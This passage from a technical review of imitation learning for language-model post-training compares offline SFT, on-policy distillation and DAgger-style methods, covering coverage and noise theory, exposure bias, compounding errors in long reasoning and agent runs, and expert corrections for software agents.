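Both analyses are about how closely the student's writing resembles the expert's, which is a poor guide to how often the student is right. In *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) compared DeepSeek-R1-0528, a reasoning model with almost 700 billion parameters, with an 8-billion-parameter student distilled from it, using 840 responses from each on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students. The shares of responses containing the word "wait" differed by 29 percentage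 points, and response lengths differed by a similar amount, but success rates differed by only 5.5 points. A theory of when interaction helps therefore has to account for the reward.

### Solutions the expert rarely shows

Zhang and colleagues propose that offline imitation fails a limited student because the expert rarely demonstrates the solutions that the student could learn. Suppose a strong model answers the question about the primes with just "77" in 999 of 1,000 responses, and writes out the running totals in the other. A small student cannot add eight numbers in a single step, but it could learn to write running totals. Its best policy would be as accurate as the expert, but only one of the 1,000 responses demonstrates that policy.

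Their theorem treats the whole response as a single action, so that $H = 1$. Let $\pi_S$ be the best policy in the student's class. The mismatch between expert and student is the coverage coefficient

$$C = \max_{x,y}\frac{\pi_S(y \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}$$

It equals 1 if the student can represent an expert that earns the full reward, and 1,000 in the example. For any offline learner, there is a problem on which the expert and the best student both earn the full reward of 1, but the learner's expected loss after $N$ demonstrations is at least of order

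$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{C\log|\Pi|}{N}\right\}$$

The proof uses a problem much like the example, with three possible responses to every prompt. One always earns the reward, but the learner cannot produce it. The learner can produce the other two, only one of which is correct. The expert gives the response the learner cannot produce with probability $1 - 1/C$, and the correct one it can produce with probability $1/C$. With $C = 1{,}000$ and 1,000 demonstrations for one prompt, the chance that the useful response never appears is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 0.37. If it never does, the learner has to guess and is wrong half the time, so its expected loss is about 0.18. With 100 such prompts, $\log|\Pi|$ is 69, and an offline learner needs on the order of 69,000 demonstrations, compared with on the order of 69 if $C$ were 1.

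An online learner can generate one of its two responses and query the probability that the expert assigns to it. This probability is 0.001 for the correct response and 0 for the wrong one, so one query per prompt is enough to identify the correct response.

Errors cannot compound in a problem with one step, so this advantage is separate from the one that motivated DAgger. It comes from having the teacher score a response that the student can produce, which changes both who writes the text and what training signal is attached to it. On-policy data alone would not be enough. When $H = 1$, the prompt is the only state, so a DAgger-style learner that asked the expert for an answer would collect the same demonstrations as before.

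The student must also be able to find the useful response. Zhang and colleagues prove an upper bound for online learning that depends on the coverage of the student's starting model instead of the expert's. The coverage coefficient is 2 if the starting model writes each of two possible responses half the time. A starting model that almost never writes a correct solution gains little from the teacher's scores. The algorithm behind the bound samples all responses from the starting model, not from an updated student, so for this bound the data need to be on-policy only in the loose sense.

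### When the teacher's scores mislead

A response can get a high score from the expert without earning a high reward. An expert may also prefer short answers or a certain style, and a limited student may have to give up accuracy to satisfy those preferences. Zhang and colleagues give a geometric example. Each response is a point in the plane and earns a reward of 1 if it lies on or above the horizontal axis. The expert's responses are normally distributed around $(-2, 2)$, with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. The student's responses have the same spread, and training can move only their center.

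The KL divergence between two such distributions is half the squared distance between their centers, so imitation moves the student's center as close to the expert's as the student's limits allow. A student that must keep its center on the vertical axis ends up at $(0, 2)$ and earns an expected reward of 0.977, the same as the expert. A student whose two coordinates must be equal ends up at $(0, 0)$ and earns 0.5, because half its responses fall below the horizontal axis. It could have earned 0.999 with a center at $(3, 3)$, but that point is farther from the expert's center, so imitation favors $(0, 0)$.

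The KL divergence between these distributions is the same in both directions, so SFT with unlimited demonstrations would stop at the same two points. The example therefore shows when an expert is a bad teacher for a particular student, not that online imitation has an advantage over offline imitation.

A general condition follows from splitting the expert's score for a response into three parts:

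$$\text{score}(x,y) = \alpha\, r(x,y) + h(x,y) + b(x)$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $\alpha$ is the weight that the score gives to it, $h$ collects the expert's other preferences, and $b$ depends only on the prompt. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average score of a policy's responses, $V(\pi)$ their average reward and $h(\pi)$ the average of $h$. Subtracting the scores of two policies cancels $b$, which gives

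$$\alpha\big(V(\pi_S) - V(\pi)\big) = J(\pi_S) - J(\pi) + h(\pi) - h(\pi_S)$$

Training on the scores brings $J(\pi)$ to within $\epsilon$ of the best possible value. If no policy with such a high score can gain more than $\delta$ over $\pi_S$ through the expert's other preferences, the loss in reward is at most $(\epsilon + \delta)/\alpha$. This loss is small if the scores closely track the reward, and it can also be small if the student cannot act on the expert's other preferences. For instance, an expert's preference for brevity does no harm if every student policy with a good score has to reason at length.

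To test the condition, Zhang and colleagues used on-policy distillation to train the same student, the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, with each of two 7-billion-parameter teachers. The student's average accuracy on AIME 2024 and 2025 rose from 25.0% to 32.8% with Skywork-OR1-Math-7B as the teacher, but only to 27.1% with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The researchers then estimated $(\epsilon + \delta)/\alpha$ from 162 saved versions of the student, and the estimate was lower for the Skywork teacher throughout.

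A teacher's size clearly does not determine how much it can teach. But the test is weak support for the condition. The estimate uses the measured rewards of the same students whose improvement it is meant to explain, so it could not have predicted which teacher would do better. The experiment also has no SFT group, so it does not measure what the student gained from interaction.

### Learning values instead of actions

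A limited student may not need to copy the expert's choices. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) studies students that can represent the expert's value function, the $Q_h(x,a)$ from the definition of recoverability, which gives the expected reward if the expert takes over after action $a$. This function can be much simpler than the expert's policy. For example, an expert might add some lists of numbers in order and others in pairs, following a rule too complicated for the student to learn. If both methods always give the right total, they have the same value, and the student can ignore the rule.

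Their algorithm, OVI, builds a policy one step at a time:

1. Run the policy built so far up to step $h$, and ask the expert which action it would take in each state reached.
2. Among the candidate value functions, find the one under which the expert's actions beat the learner's by the widest margin.
3. Shift the learner toward the actions that this function rates highly, and go back to step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.
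4. Average the policies from these rounds, and move on to step $h+1$ of the task.

The learner never observes a reward. The number of expert queries grows polynomially with $H$ and depends on the size of the class of value functions rather than that of a class of policies.

Fixed demonstrations do not allow the same shortcut. Viano and colleagues construct a pair of two-step problems with three states and two candidate value functions. Any offline learner that derives its actions from those value functions loses at least 0.25 in expected reward on one of the problems, even with unlimited demonstrations. When two actions have the same value, such a learner chooses between them at random, while the expert may always choose the same one. The learner then reaches a state that appears in no demonstration, so it has not learned how to act there. An online learner can visit that state and ask the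 expert which action to take.

This result isolates the effect of on-policy data better than the three-response problem does, because on-policy and off-policy training both use the expert's action as the signal and differ only in where the states come from. As in the problem that motivated DAgger, the student reaches unfamiliar states, but here the cause is its limited representation, and this can happen in only two steps.

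The experiments used four simple simulated control tasks. The expert was a network with two hidden layers of 64 units, and the learners had between 2 and 64 units per layer. Cloning and DAgger both did well with 64 units per layer but got worse as the learner shrank. OVI did best at every width and still performed well with only 2 units per layer. DAgger also queries the expert on the learner's own states, so those queries alone were not enough to make the small networks perform well.

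Viano and colleagues have not tested the method on language models. For a math problem, the value function would be the probability that the expert reaches the right answer from a given partial solution. Developers already train process reward models to judge partial solutions, so the assumption that a student could represent such a function is plausible.

### How much the teacher reveals

When a student submits its own text, the teacher can return its full next-token distribution at each position or only the probability of the token the student wrote. Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026), in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, show that this choice can matter more than whether the student or the teacher writes the text. They measure success by the reverse KL between student and teacher over whole responses and allow for misspecification.

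With full distributions, the best achievable guarantee is the same for online and offline learners. After $T$ responses, the reverse KL of the learned policy is at most of order

$$B\left(L^* + \frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{T}\right)$$

where $L^*$ is the smallest reverse KL that any student policy can reach, $\delta$ is again the failure probability, and $B$ limits how much of a policy's divergence can come from rare responses. ($B$ may itself grow with the length of the task.)

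If the teacher reveals only the probability of the token in the text, the online learner is at a disadvantage. Suppose the teacher strongly prefers one token out of 1,000. A demonstration reveals that token at once, but a student that submits its own guesses usually learns only that each guess was poor, and would need about 500 on average to find the right one. Liu and colleagues prove that the online learner can need more data by a factor that grows almost in proportion to the number of possible actions, if the policy class is rich enough. Under their assumptions, the offline learner does not need this extra data.

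This does not contradict the theorem of Zhang and colleagues, in which offline learners need more data, because a student can be close to the best achievable reverse KL and still give wrong answers. In the primes example, the best student always writes a response that the expert gives a probability of 0.001, so its reverse KL is $\ln 1000$, or about 6.9. If the expert gave the wrong response a probability of one in a million, a student that always wrote it would have a reverse KL of 13.8, only twice as much. A guarantee that multiplies $L^*$ by $B$ does not rule that student out. The offline result is therefore reassuring mainly when some student policy comes close to the teacher.

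Liu and colleagues also found a weakness in the usual online objectives, which evaluate candidate policies on prefixes generated by earlier students. A good policy may do badly after a prefix that it almost never generates itself. If training starts with a bad policy that often generates this prefix, the good policy looks worse than it is, and training keeps the bad one. They fix this by reducing the weight of any prefix that the candidate would generate less often than the student that produced it. The algorithm has to keep a separate weight for every policy in the class, so it is not yet practical for neural networks, and they report no experiments.

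### Experts that make random errors

*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* keeps the assumption that the student can represent the expert but allows errors in the demonstrations. At each step, the demonstrator follows a clean expert $\pi^*$ with probability $1-\eta$ and otherwise draws its action from a noise distribution $\nu$:

$$\pi^*_\eta = (1-\eta)\,\pi^* + \eta\,\nu$$

The learner can observe only this noisy expert but has to compete with the clean one. The basic version of the theory assumes the learner knows both $\eta$ and $\nu$.

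Fixed demonstrations can be nearly useless. Suppose two candidate policies differ only at the last of 1,000 steps, and only if every earlier step was correct. With $\eta = 0.01$, a demonstration stays free of noise for 1,000 steps with probability $0.99^{1000}$, or about 1 in 23,000. If one slip leaves the correct path for good, demonstrations with a slip do not help to choose between the candidates. An online learner can follow the correct path to the last step and ask the expert there, and the answer is right about 99% of the time.

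The offline bound has the same form. For a deterministic clean expert, the number of demonstrations needed for a loss of $\epsilon$ is of order

$$(1-\eta)^{-(H+2)}\,\frac{\log|\Pi|}{\epsilon}$$

and no offline algorithm can avoid the exponential growth in the worst case. The penalty depends mainly on $\eta H$, the expected number of slips in one demonstration. One slip per demonstration multiplies the data requirement by about 3, ten slips by about 23,000, and twenty by more than 500 million.

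The online algorithm in the paper, NAIL, starts with equal weight on every policy in the class. In each round it runs the weighted mixture, asks the noisy expert for an action in every state visited, and raises the weights of the policies that best predict the answers. The number of rounds it needs is of order

$$\frac{H^2\log|\Pi|}{\epsilon^2(1-\eta)^2}$$

which grows polynomially with the length of the task. For a deterministic clean expert, a variant of the algorithm removes the dependence on $H$ altogether. It does not need to know $\eta$ or $\nu$, provided that the noise is not too strong and does not favor any single action too heavily.

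Interaction helps most when the expert is deterministic. For stochastic experts in general, with $\eta = 0.01$ and $H = 1{,}000$, the offline bound is about 2.3 million times $\log|\Pi|/\epsilon^2$ and the online bound is about 1.0 million times $\log|\Pi|/\epsilon^2$. Both bounds leave out constants, so they are practically equal. But the offline bound grows exponentially with the length of the task, and at 2,000 steps it is more than 10,000 times as large as the online bound.

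The exponential scaling also depends on requiring the learner to outperform the noisy expert. If the learner only had to match the expert, the theorem of Foster and colleagues would still apply, and fixed demonstrations would be enough.

The paper's first experiment had small transformers add 31 numbers modulo 7, writing the running total after each number. In the noisy condition, the teacher replaced each total with a random digit 20% of the time, and after the first wrong total it wrote only random digits. About 3 in 1,000 demonstrations had no errors. Models trained by cloning learned nothing from the demonstrations. Standard on-policy distillation also failed, even though it trains on the student's own text. A practical version of NAIL reached perfect accuracy. It differs from standard distillation mainly in that the student writes greedily, always choosing its most probable token. Random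 sampling adds errors by the student, and in this task the teacher's advice is useless after an error.

Such severe noise favors the theory, and the paper itself calls the model pessimistic. Real writers often notice and correct their mistakes. At some intermediate settings, a little noise even helped cloning, probably because it exposed the student to more varied states.

The second experiment used GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The teacher was a version of Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters, and the student was a version with 270 million. The researchers varied the noise by changing the sampling temperature. Higher temperatures make improbable tokens more likely. The teacher solved 60% of the test problems at temperature 1 but none at temperature 4, where much of its output was random characters. SFT on the text from temperature 4 lowered the student's accuracy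 from 9% to 0%. Standard on-policy distillation also lowered it to 0%, and only the greedy methods raised it.

Every online method clearly beat SFT with the teacher at temperature 1, and the best ones reached about 40%. But the student was much smaller than the teacher, and the paper calls this setting "likely misspecified". The result fits Zhang and colleagues' explanation at least as well as the noise-based one.

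### Teachers that share the student's architecture

Misspecification and expert noise lead to different predictions when the teacher and student share an architecture. Such a teacher is realizable, since the student could in principle copy its parameters. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* cites earlier work in which a teacher of this kind was trained by reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation still outperformed SFT. Misspecification cannot explain that result, and the paper proposes expert noise as the reason. However, Zhang and colleagues also tested a teacher with the student's architecture and found no advantage for on-policy distillation.

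They took a base model, trained it with reinforcement learning on checked answers, and used the result as the expert. They then went back to the base model and trained one copy with SFT on the expert's samples and another with on-policy distillation from the same expert. They did this for three tasks:

- Countdown asks for an arithmetic expression that reaches a target, such as making 24 from 8, 3, 2 and 1. The base model was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.
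- For GSM8K, they used Llama-3.2-3B after a first round of fine-tuning on reasoning examples.
- For DeepScaleR, a set of 40,000 math problems, they used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and tested it on the MATH benchmark and AIME.

On all three tasks, SFT matched the expert, and on-policy distillation was neither more accurate nor faster to train. The training responses for DeepScaleR could be as long as 8,192 tokens, so errors could have compounded over many tokens. SFT also needed far fewer samples than the reinforcement learning that produced the expert.

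Students fell well short of the same-family expert when they learned Countdown from ground-truth solutions, or GSM8K from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a far larger model that solves over 95% of the problems. They also forgot more. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, dropped by more than 2 points after SFT on DeepSeek's solutions, but by at most 0.5 points after SFT on the same-family expert's demonstrations. On Countdown problems with larger numbers than in training, SFT on the expert's demonstrations again matched the expert, while SFT on the ground-truth solutions did much worse.

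These results count against the idea that SFT is inferior simply because the learner did not generate the training text. They do not show that imitation can replace reinforcement learning, because the expert acquired its skill from outcome rewards. SFT was then enough to pass that skill on to a copy of the model the expert was trained from.

| Experiment | Teacher and student | Noise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
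| Three tasks, Zhang and colleagues | Same starting model | Ordinary sampling | SFT matched the teacher, and on-policy distillation added nothing |
| Modular addition, *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* | Same kind of small transformer | None | SFT learned fastest |
| Modular addition, same paper | Same kind of small transformer | 20% per total, ruining the rest | Only the greedy online methods succeeded |
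| GSM8K, same paper | 1 billion and 270 million parameters | Ordinary sampling | All online methods beat SFT |

The experiments conflict less than the two explanations do. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* takes its claim about shared architectures from earlier work and does not test it on a language task. In its only experiment with a realizable and clean expert, SFT learned fastest, as Zhang and colleagues would predict. But that comparison favored SFT, because even in the clean condition the online teacher gave random advice after the student's first mistake, while the fixed demonstrations contained no mistakes.

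A difference in the teachers' training histories could explain the disagreement. A shared architecture guarantees only that some setting of the student's parameters reproduces the teacher. Zhang and colleagues' experts started from the same weights as their students, and a small KL penalty discouraged them from drifting away. Their text was off-policy by definition, but it was probably close to what the students would have written. A teacher with the same architecture but a different training history might write text that is much less familiar to the student, and SFT might then fall short even though the teacher is realizable. The failures with outside demonstrations can't show whether unfamiliar text alone is enough to make SFT fall short, because DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp is both unfamiliar in style and too large for the student to represent.

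The amount of harmful noise may also differ between Countdown and modular addition. Zhang and colleagues sampled the Countdown demonstrations at temperature 1 without filtering out improbable tokens, so the expert's random slips stayed in the data. SFT still matched the expert, so either these slips were rare or the expert recovered from most of them. The theory predicts a large penalty only when a typical demonstration contains several slips that ruin what follows, as in modular addition.

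Finally, Zhang and colleagues tested whether the student matched its teacher, while the noise theory is about whether the student can match a cleaner version of the teacher. A teacher that seldom spoils its answers leaves little room for improvement, and a noisier one might leave more. Neither paper varied the noise of a same-family teacher on a language task. Training both kinds of student on such a teacher at several temperatures would test the noise explanation directly. Repeating the comparison with a teacher of the same architecture but different starting weights would show how much the result depends on teacher and student sharing those weights.

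## Whether mistakes compound in long texts and agent runs

In the theory, the largest losses come from mistakes that ruin everything after them. Language models might seem especially prone to such mistakes because they cannot change what they have already written. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) illustrates this limit with a puzzle about the prices of a pen and a pencil, which add up to $2.50. The pencil is $2 more expensive. The prompt asks for the pen's price first, then an explanation. If a model starts with the wrong price, its explanation may still reach the right one, 25 cents, but the wrong answer stays at the top. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) describes a similar problem in synthetic math exercises, where the most common mistake is to start calculating a quantity before working out the values it depends on. Once the model has named that quantity, it cannot erase the name.

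The objection also has a mathematical form. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the other steps, and never repairs a mistake. Its chance of completing $t$ steps is $p^t$, which falls to a success rate $s$ when

$$t = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model that is 99% accurate per step fails half the time on tasks of 69 steps, and raising its accuracy to 99.9% extends that length to 693 steps. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) uses similar reasoning to argue that a model cannot roll back an early error, and proposes a way to correct faulty segments of text.

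A model that can't delete what it has written can still recover from an error if it notices the error and corrects it before answering. For example, a model adding the primes below 20 might write "2, 3, 5, 7, 9", then note that 9 is 3 times 3, start the list again and finish with the correct sum, 77. A checker that grades only the final number will give it full reward. Reasoning models, which write out a long stretch of working before they answer, often backtrack in this way.

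Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured how much it helps a model to write out its working. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then asked for the sum of the numbers for a list of words. Models that had to answer at once failed on lists of more than six words, even DeepSeek-V3, which has 670 billion parameters. Its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, handled more than 100. At an accuracy of at least 80%, Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 words and GPT-5 managed 2,176. If GPT-5 never repaired a mistake, the formula implies that it made only about one mistake in every 10,000 steps. The experiment doesn't show whether the models rarely made mistakes or often repaired them, but either would allow a long answer to succeed even though the model can't erase anything.

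### The exposure-bias debate

Long before reasoning models, researchers used the term "exposure bias" for the mismatch between the correct prefixes a model trains on and the prefixes it writes itself. In *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) warned that the resulting errors could accumulate quickly. They proposed mixing the model's own tokens into the training prefixes, starting with a few and adding more as training went on.

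*Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (2019) describes scheduled sampling, in which the model samples a token at each position and a random draw decides whether that token or the correct one goes into the prefix. Training then raises the probability of the next token in the original text. The method improved results on several tasks and contributed to the winning entry in a 2015 image-captioning contest.

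Scheduled sampling puts some of the model's own tokens in the prefix but still uses the next token of the original text as the target, even when it no longer fits. Suppose the original text is "2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13" and the model's own 9 replaces the 11 in the prefix. The next target is still 13, so the model learns to follow 9 with 13 and leave out 11. With DAgger, the expert would choose what to write after the 9. Because of this flaw, the successes and failures of scheduled sampling are poor evidence about exposure bias.

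For several years, researchers proposed remedies for exposure bias without measuring how serious it was. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) measured it directly in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*. They trained a transformer on Wikipedia and had it continue articles from a 20-token opening plus another 20 to 60 tokens, which came either from the real article or from the model. If exposure bias were serious, the model should have continued the real text much better than its own, and the gap should have grown with the length of the prefix.

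On five automatic measures of quality and diversity, models did at most about 1% better when continuing real text than when continuing their own. Human raters scored continuations of real text about 1% higher for quality and 3 to 4% higher for consistency with the preceding text, and these differences did not clearly grow with length. When He and colleagues shuffled the words of the real text they gave the model, quality fell noticeably, but the damage faded as the model wrote more, an effect they called "self-recovery".

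The automatic measures give high scores to text that resembles Wikipedia, even though such text can be full of false statements. He and colleagues also point out that a model that ignored its prefix would pass their test. Their results show that a model can return to fluent prose after a bad start, which is much easier than returning to a correct calculation.

*Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) reached the opposite conclusion by applying the theory of imitation learning. The learner was GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, and a copy fine-tuned on Wikipedia served as the expert. The learner wrote up to 512 tokens from each of 20,000 openings. The researchers measured the KL divergence between the expert's and the learner's next-token probabilities at every position, then divided the running total by the average divergence per token on real text. This ratio equals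 the number of tokens if errors do not accumulate, and the square of that number in Ross and Bagnell's worst case.

The accumulated error grew slightly faster than linearly. The theory predicts faster-than-linear growth, but the totals were much closer to the linear case than to the near-quadratic growth Arora and colleagues describe. When the model always chose its most probable token, the error was 61% higher than it would have been without accumulation. At 512 tokens, an excess of 61% gives a ratio of about 824, compared with 512 for no accumulation and 262,144 for the worst case.

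The excess also depended on how the model chose its tokens, falling from 39% with ordinary sampling to 25% at a higher temperature, even with the same model parameters. Always choosing the most probable token often made GPT-2 loop, and in one example it kept repeating a sentence about a naval blockade. Much of the accumulated error may therefore come from repetition, which a little randomness can break. Another weakness of the measurement is that its expert, a fine-tuned GPT-2, may itself predict poorly how repetitive text should continue.

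The two findings conflict less than their conclusions. Arora and colleagues found that the excess grew roughly in proportion to length. At that rate, an excess of 39% at 512 tokens with ordinary sampling would have been only about 5% at 60 tokens, where He and colleagues' main measurements ended. An increase that small could easily look flat over so short a range.

### Errors that make further errors more likely

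An early mistake can carry into later steps that are otherwise correct, as in the running count. It can also make new mistakes more likely.

Sinha and colleagues tested whether mistakes lead to new ones using a multi-turn version of their addition task. Each turn supplied one more word, and the model had to add its number to the running total and report the result. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong.

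Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best open model in this test, Qwen3-32B without reasoning, had made at least one mistake in more than half its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on, so a constant error rate could not explain the failures.

To test whether this decline came only from the growing length of the context, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and varied the share that were wrong. At the same context length, accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of wrong answers rose. Larger models were less affected by length, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct, but even these got worse when it contained errors.

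The effect disappeared in the Qwen3 models when reasoning was switched on, and their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made the models less likely to continue patterns in their context, or that removing the working from earlier turns may have helped. Ordinary models that reasoned step by step still did worse after errors, so step-by-step reasoning alone was not enough. Hiding older turns from a model without reasoning also reduced the effect, which supports the second explanation. The experiment cannot show that on-policy training made the difference, because the reasoning models also differed from the others in their reward signal and context.

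In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 8 reasoning tasks with failed attempts at the same problem in context. Performance dropped by 10 to 20%, and the new attempts tended to repeat the structure of the old errors. Neither external feedback nor the model's own correct judgment that the earlier attempt was wrong fully removed the effect. The results may be worse than in the addition experiment because a model can recompute a sum from the original numbers without looking at its earlier answers, while the approach in a failed solution to a hard problem is difficult to ignore.

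*Pigeonholing* (2026) found similar failures in ten models. When given misleading context, they made mistakes on problems they could solve without it. Training the models to resist misleading context restored much of their original ability. This training did not always help them correct their own mistakes over several turns, partly because some of those mistakes were on problems they could not solve to begin with. In general, a model's mistakes cluster on problems that are hard for it, so a second mistake on the same problem need not result from the first.

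*Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) traced 70 to 90% of wrong final answers in multi-turn conversations to the model's earlier responses. GPT-4o assigned the causes. It saw only conversations that ended in a wrong answer, so the figure doesn't measure how often a model makes an early mistake and recovers.

### Agents that change their surroundings

The comparison with robotics is closest for agents, because their actions change the environment they act in next. If a software agent edits the wrong file, the edit stays on disk and later tests run on the altered code. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) therefore includes tool outputs and memory contents in an agent's state, along with the text it has written.

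Agents often carry mistakes forward in long runs. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) found that most failures in data-analysis sessions, including 52% of GPT-5.4's, were errors specific to long tasks. The largest group was steps that were correct in themselves but started from a wrong intermediate result. Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and estimated that in 20 to 48% of them, depending on the benchmark, the agent kept repeating or building on its earlier mistakes.

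*ReflectPO* (2026) measured how often an agent recovers from its mistakes. Qwen3-8B worked through two benchmarks that require many tool calls, and a stronger model checked its runs for explicit errors. At least one error appeared in 79% of runs on one benchmark and 96% on the other. The agent later corrected only 18.7% of its wrong steps, and it corrected every error in only 14.2% of the runs that contained any. Qwen3-8B is a small model, and larger ones may recover more often.

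The recoverability constant $\mu$ depends on what the expert can do after taking over from the learner, so the expert may still be able to repair mistakes that the learner rarely recovers from.

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, first checked whether software agents drift away from the expert they imitate. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two students trained on its runs each attempt 10 problems 50 times. They represented the content of the history up to each turn as a vector, then measured the distance between the students' vectors and Claude's. The distance dipped slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, then rose more slowly after that. Different samples of Claude's own runs stayed close together, so runs spreading out over time does not fully explain the growth. However, the measure does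 not distinguish a mistake from a different approach that works equally well.

Research in robotics also suggests that drift doesn't explain every failure in long tasks. Many robots carry out several planned movements before looking at new camera images. The usual explanation for why this helps is that making fewer decisions leaves fewer chances for errors to compound. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested that explanation on a simulated furniture-assembly task. The best number of movements to make without looking depended somewhat on measures against compounding errors, including a variant of DAgger. It depended much more on whether the expert had relied on memory of earlier events, because the robot saw only the last two images. Language agents usually have the whole run in their context, so they are less likely to lack this kind of information.

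### On-policy expert corrections

Plain DAgger asks the expert for a single action in each state the learner reaches. Lauffer, in *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections*, gives two reasons why this is awkward for language agents. A single corrective action does not produce a finished run that a program could test, and the expert has to process the student's growing history afresh at every turn. Lauffer and colleagues instead let the expert take over once and finish the task:

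1. Pick a turn between 0 and 30 at random.
2. Let the student work on a software bug until that turn.
3. Convert the history to the expert's format and let the expert continue, without telling it that another model wrote the earlier turns.
4. When the run ends, test the resulting patch and discard the run if any test fails. Also discard runs that the student finished before the switch and runs with obvious loops, such as the same action three times in a row.
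5. Fine-tune the student on the expert's turns only, with the student's turns serving as context.

In one example, the student spent 29 turns failing to find the source of a bug. The expert then found it, wrote a patch and tested it. From such a run, the student can learn how to continue after a long unsuccessful search, which an expert's own demonstration might never show.

For the larger experiment, the student was a model with 32 billion parameters that had already trained on 2,000 of Claude's runs. Claude completed the student's unfinished runs successfully 62.3% of the time on problems that were known to be solvable, while the student alone succeeded 36% of the time. Many of the student's unfinished runs were therefore recoverable. (Song and Zheng note that even a capable teacher can give misleading guidance after a wrong start, and Claude's failures may include such cases.)

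The researchers then compared training sets of similar size on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. Training on 961 corrected runs and 961 complete expert runs raised the student's success rate from 31.2% to 39.0%. Training on 2,000 complete expert runs raised it to only 34.4%, and training on 3,000 raised it to 36.0%.

This comparison is fairly well controlled. All the training runs had to pass the tests and the filter for loops, and both sets used the same expert. The mixture contained slightly fewer runs, and in the corrected runs the student copied only the part after the switch, so having more to copy cannot explain the mixture's better result. But the two sets did not use identical problems, and 23 issues out of 500 is a modest difference. If the two models had been tested on separate samples of issues, the difference would be about one and a half standard errors.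 Testing both on the same issues makes the result somewhat more reliable.

Student-written context helped, but copying the student's own actions did not. When the researchers trained the 32-billion-parameter model on the student's turns as well as the expert's, the best result fell from 40.0% to 31.8%, almost where the student had started. Training on complete runs by the student also made it worse, even though all of those runs had passed the tests. Copying its own turns did not harm a smaller, 7-billion-parameter student, but without the filter for loops its success rate on a different set of issues, SWE-bench Lite, fell from 17% to 11%. Passing the tests shows that the final patch works, but an agent can reach a working patch after reading the same files dozens of times.

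If the benefit comes from student-written context, runs in which the student worked longer before the correction began should be more useful. The evidence for this is weak. Training on corrections that began in turns 0 to 6, 7 to 15 and 16 to 30 gave success rates of 31.0%, 32.4% and 32.6%. The highest and lowest rates differ by 8 issues out of 500.

### DAgger for software agents

In May 2026, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, returned to something closer to the original algorithm. Their students were two Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model specialized in coding. Training consisted of five rounds:

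1. Start 512 software tasks. At every turn, ask the teacher what it would do.
2. Choose at random whether to carry out the teacher's action or one by the student. The teacher acts on every turn in the first round, on 80% of turns in the second, and on 60% from then on.
3. Discard runs that do not end with a valid patch, but do not require the patch to pass any tests.
4. Train the student to reproduce the teacher's action at every turn of the remaining runs, including turns on which the student acted.

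The first round is ordinary imitation, because the student takes no actions. Later rounds place the student in states that its own actions helped create. The mixture also keeps a weak student from going off course for an entire run. Li and colleagues also tested a version in which the student starts and the teacher finishes, much as in expert corrections.

The 4-billion-parameter student reached 27.3% on SWE-bench Verified, and the 8-billion-parameter student reached 29.8%. They beat the strongest baseline, on-policy distillation, by 3.9 and 3.6 points, or about 18 and 17 of the 466 issues evaluated. The other 34 of the benchmark's 500 issues could not be built in the test environment.

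The table compares the training methods. GRPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones.

| Method | Who acts | Runs collected | Runs used | Signal | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | – | – | – | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| GRPO | Student | 8 per task on 293 tasks, in each of 3 passes | Compared by test results | Test result | 11.6% | 8.2% |
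| SFT | Teacher | 1 per task on 2,338 tasks | 684 that passed the tests | Teacher's actions | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | Student | 5 × 512 | Those with a valid patch | Teacher's scores for the student's tokens | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | Both | 5 × 512 | Those with a valid patch | Teacher's actions | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger-style | Both, at random | 5 × 512 | Those with a valid patch | Teacher's actions | 27.3% | 29.8% |

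The teacher did a similar amount of work for SFT and DAgger. It attempted all 2,338 training tasks once for SFT and suggested an action at every turn of up to 2,560 runs for DAgger. But the SFT filter discarded 71% of the teacher's runs, so DAgger may have trained on more than three times as many. The filter also removed every task the teacher failed to solve, along with any useful steps the teacher took on those harder problems. The two methods also used different learning rates.

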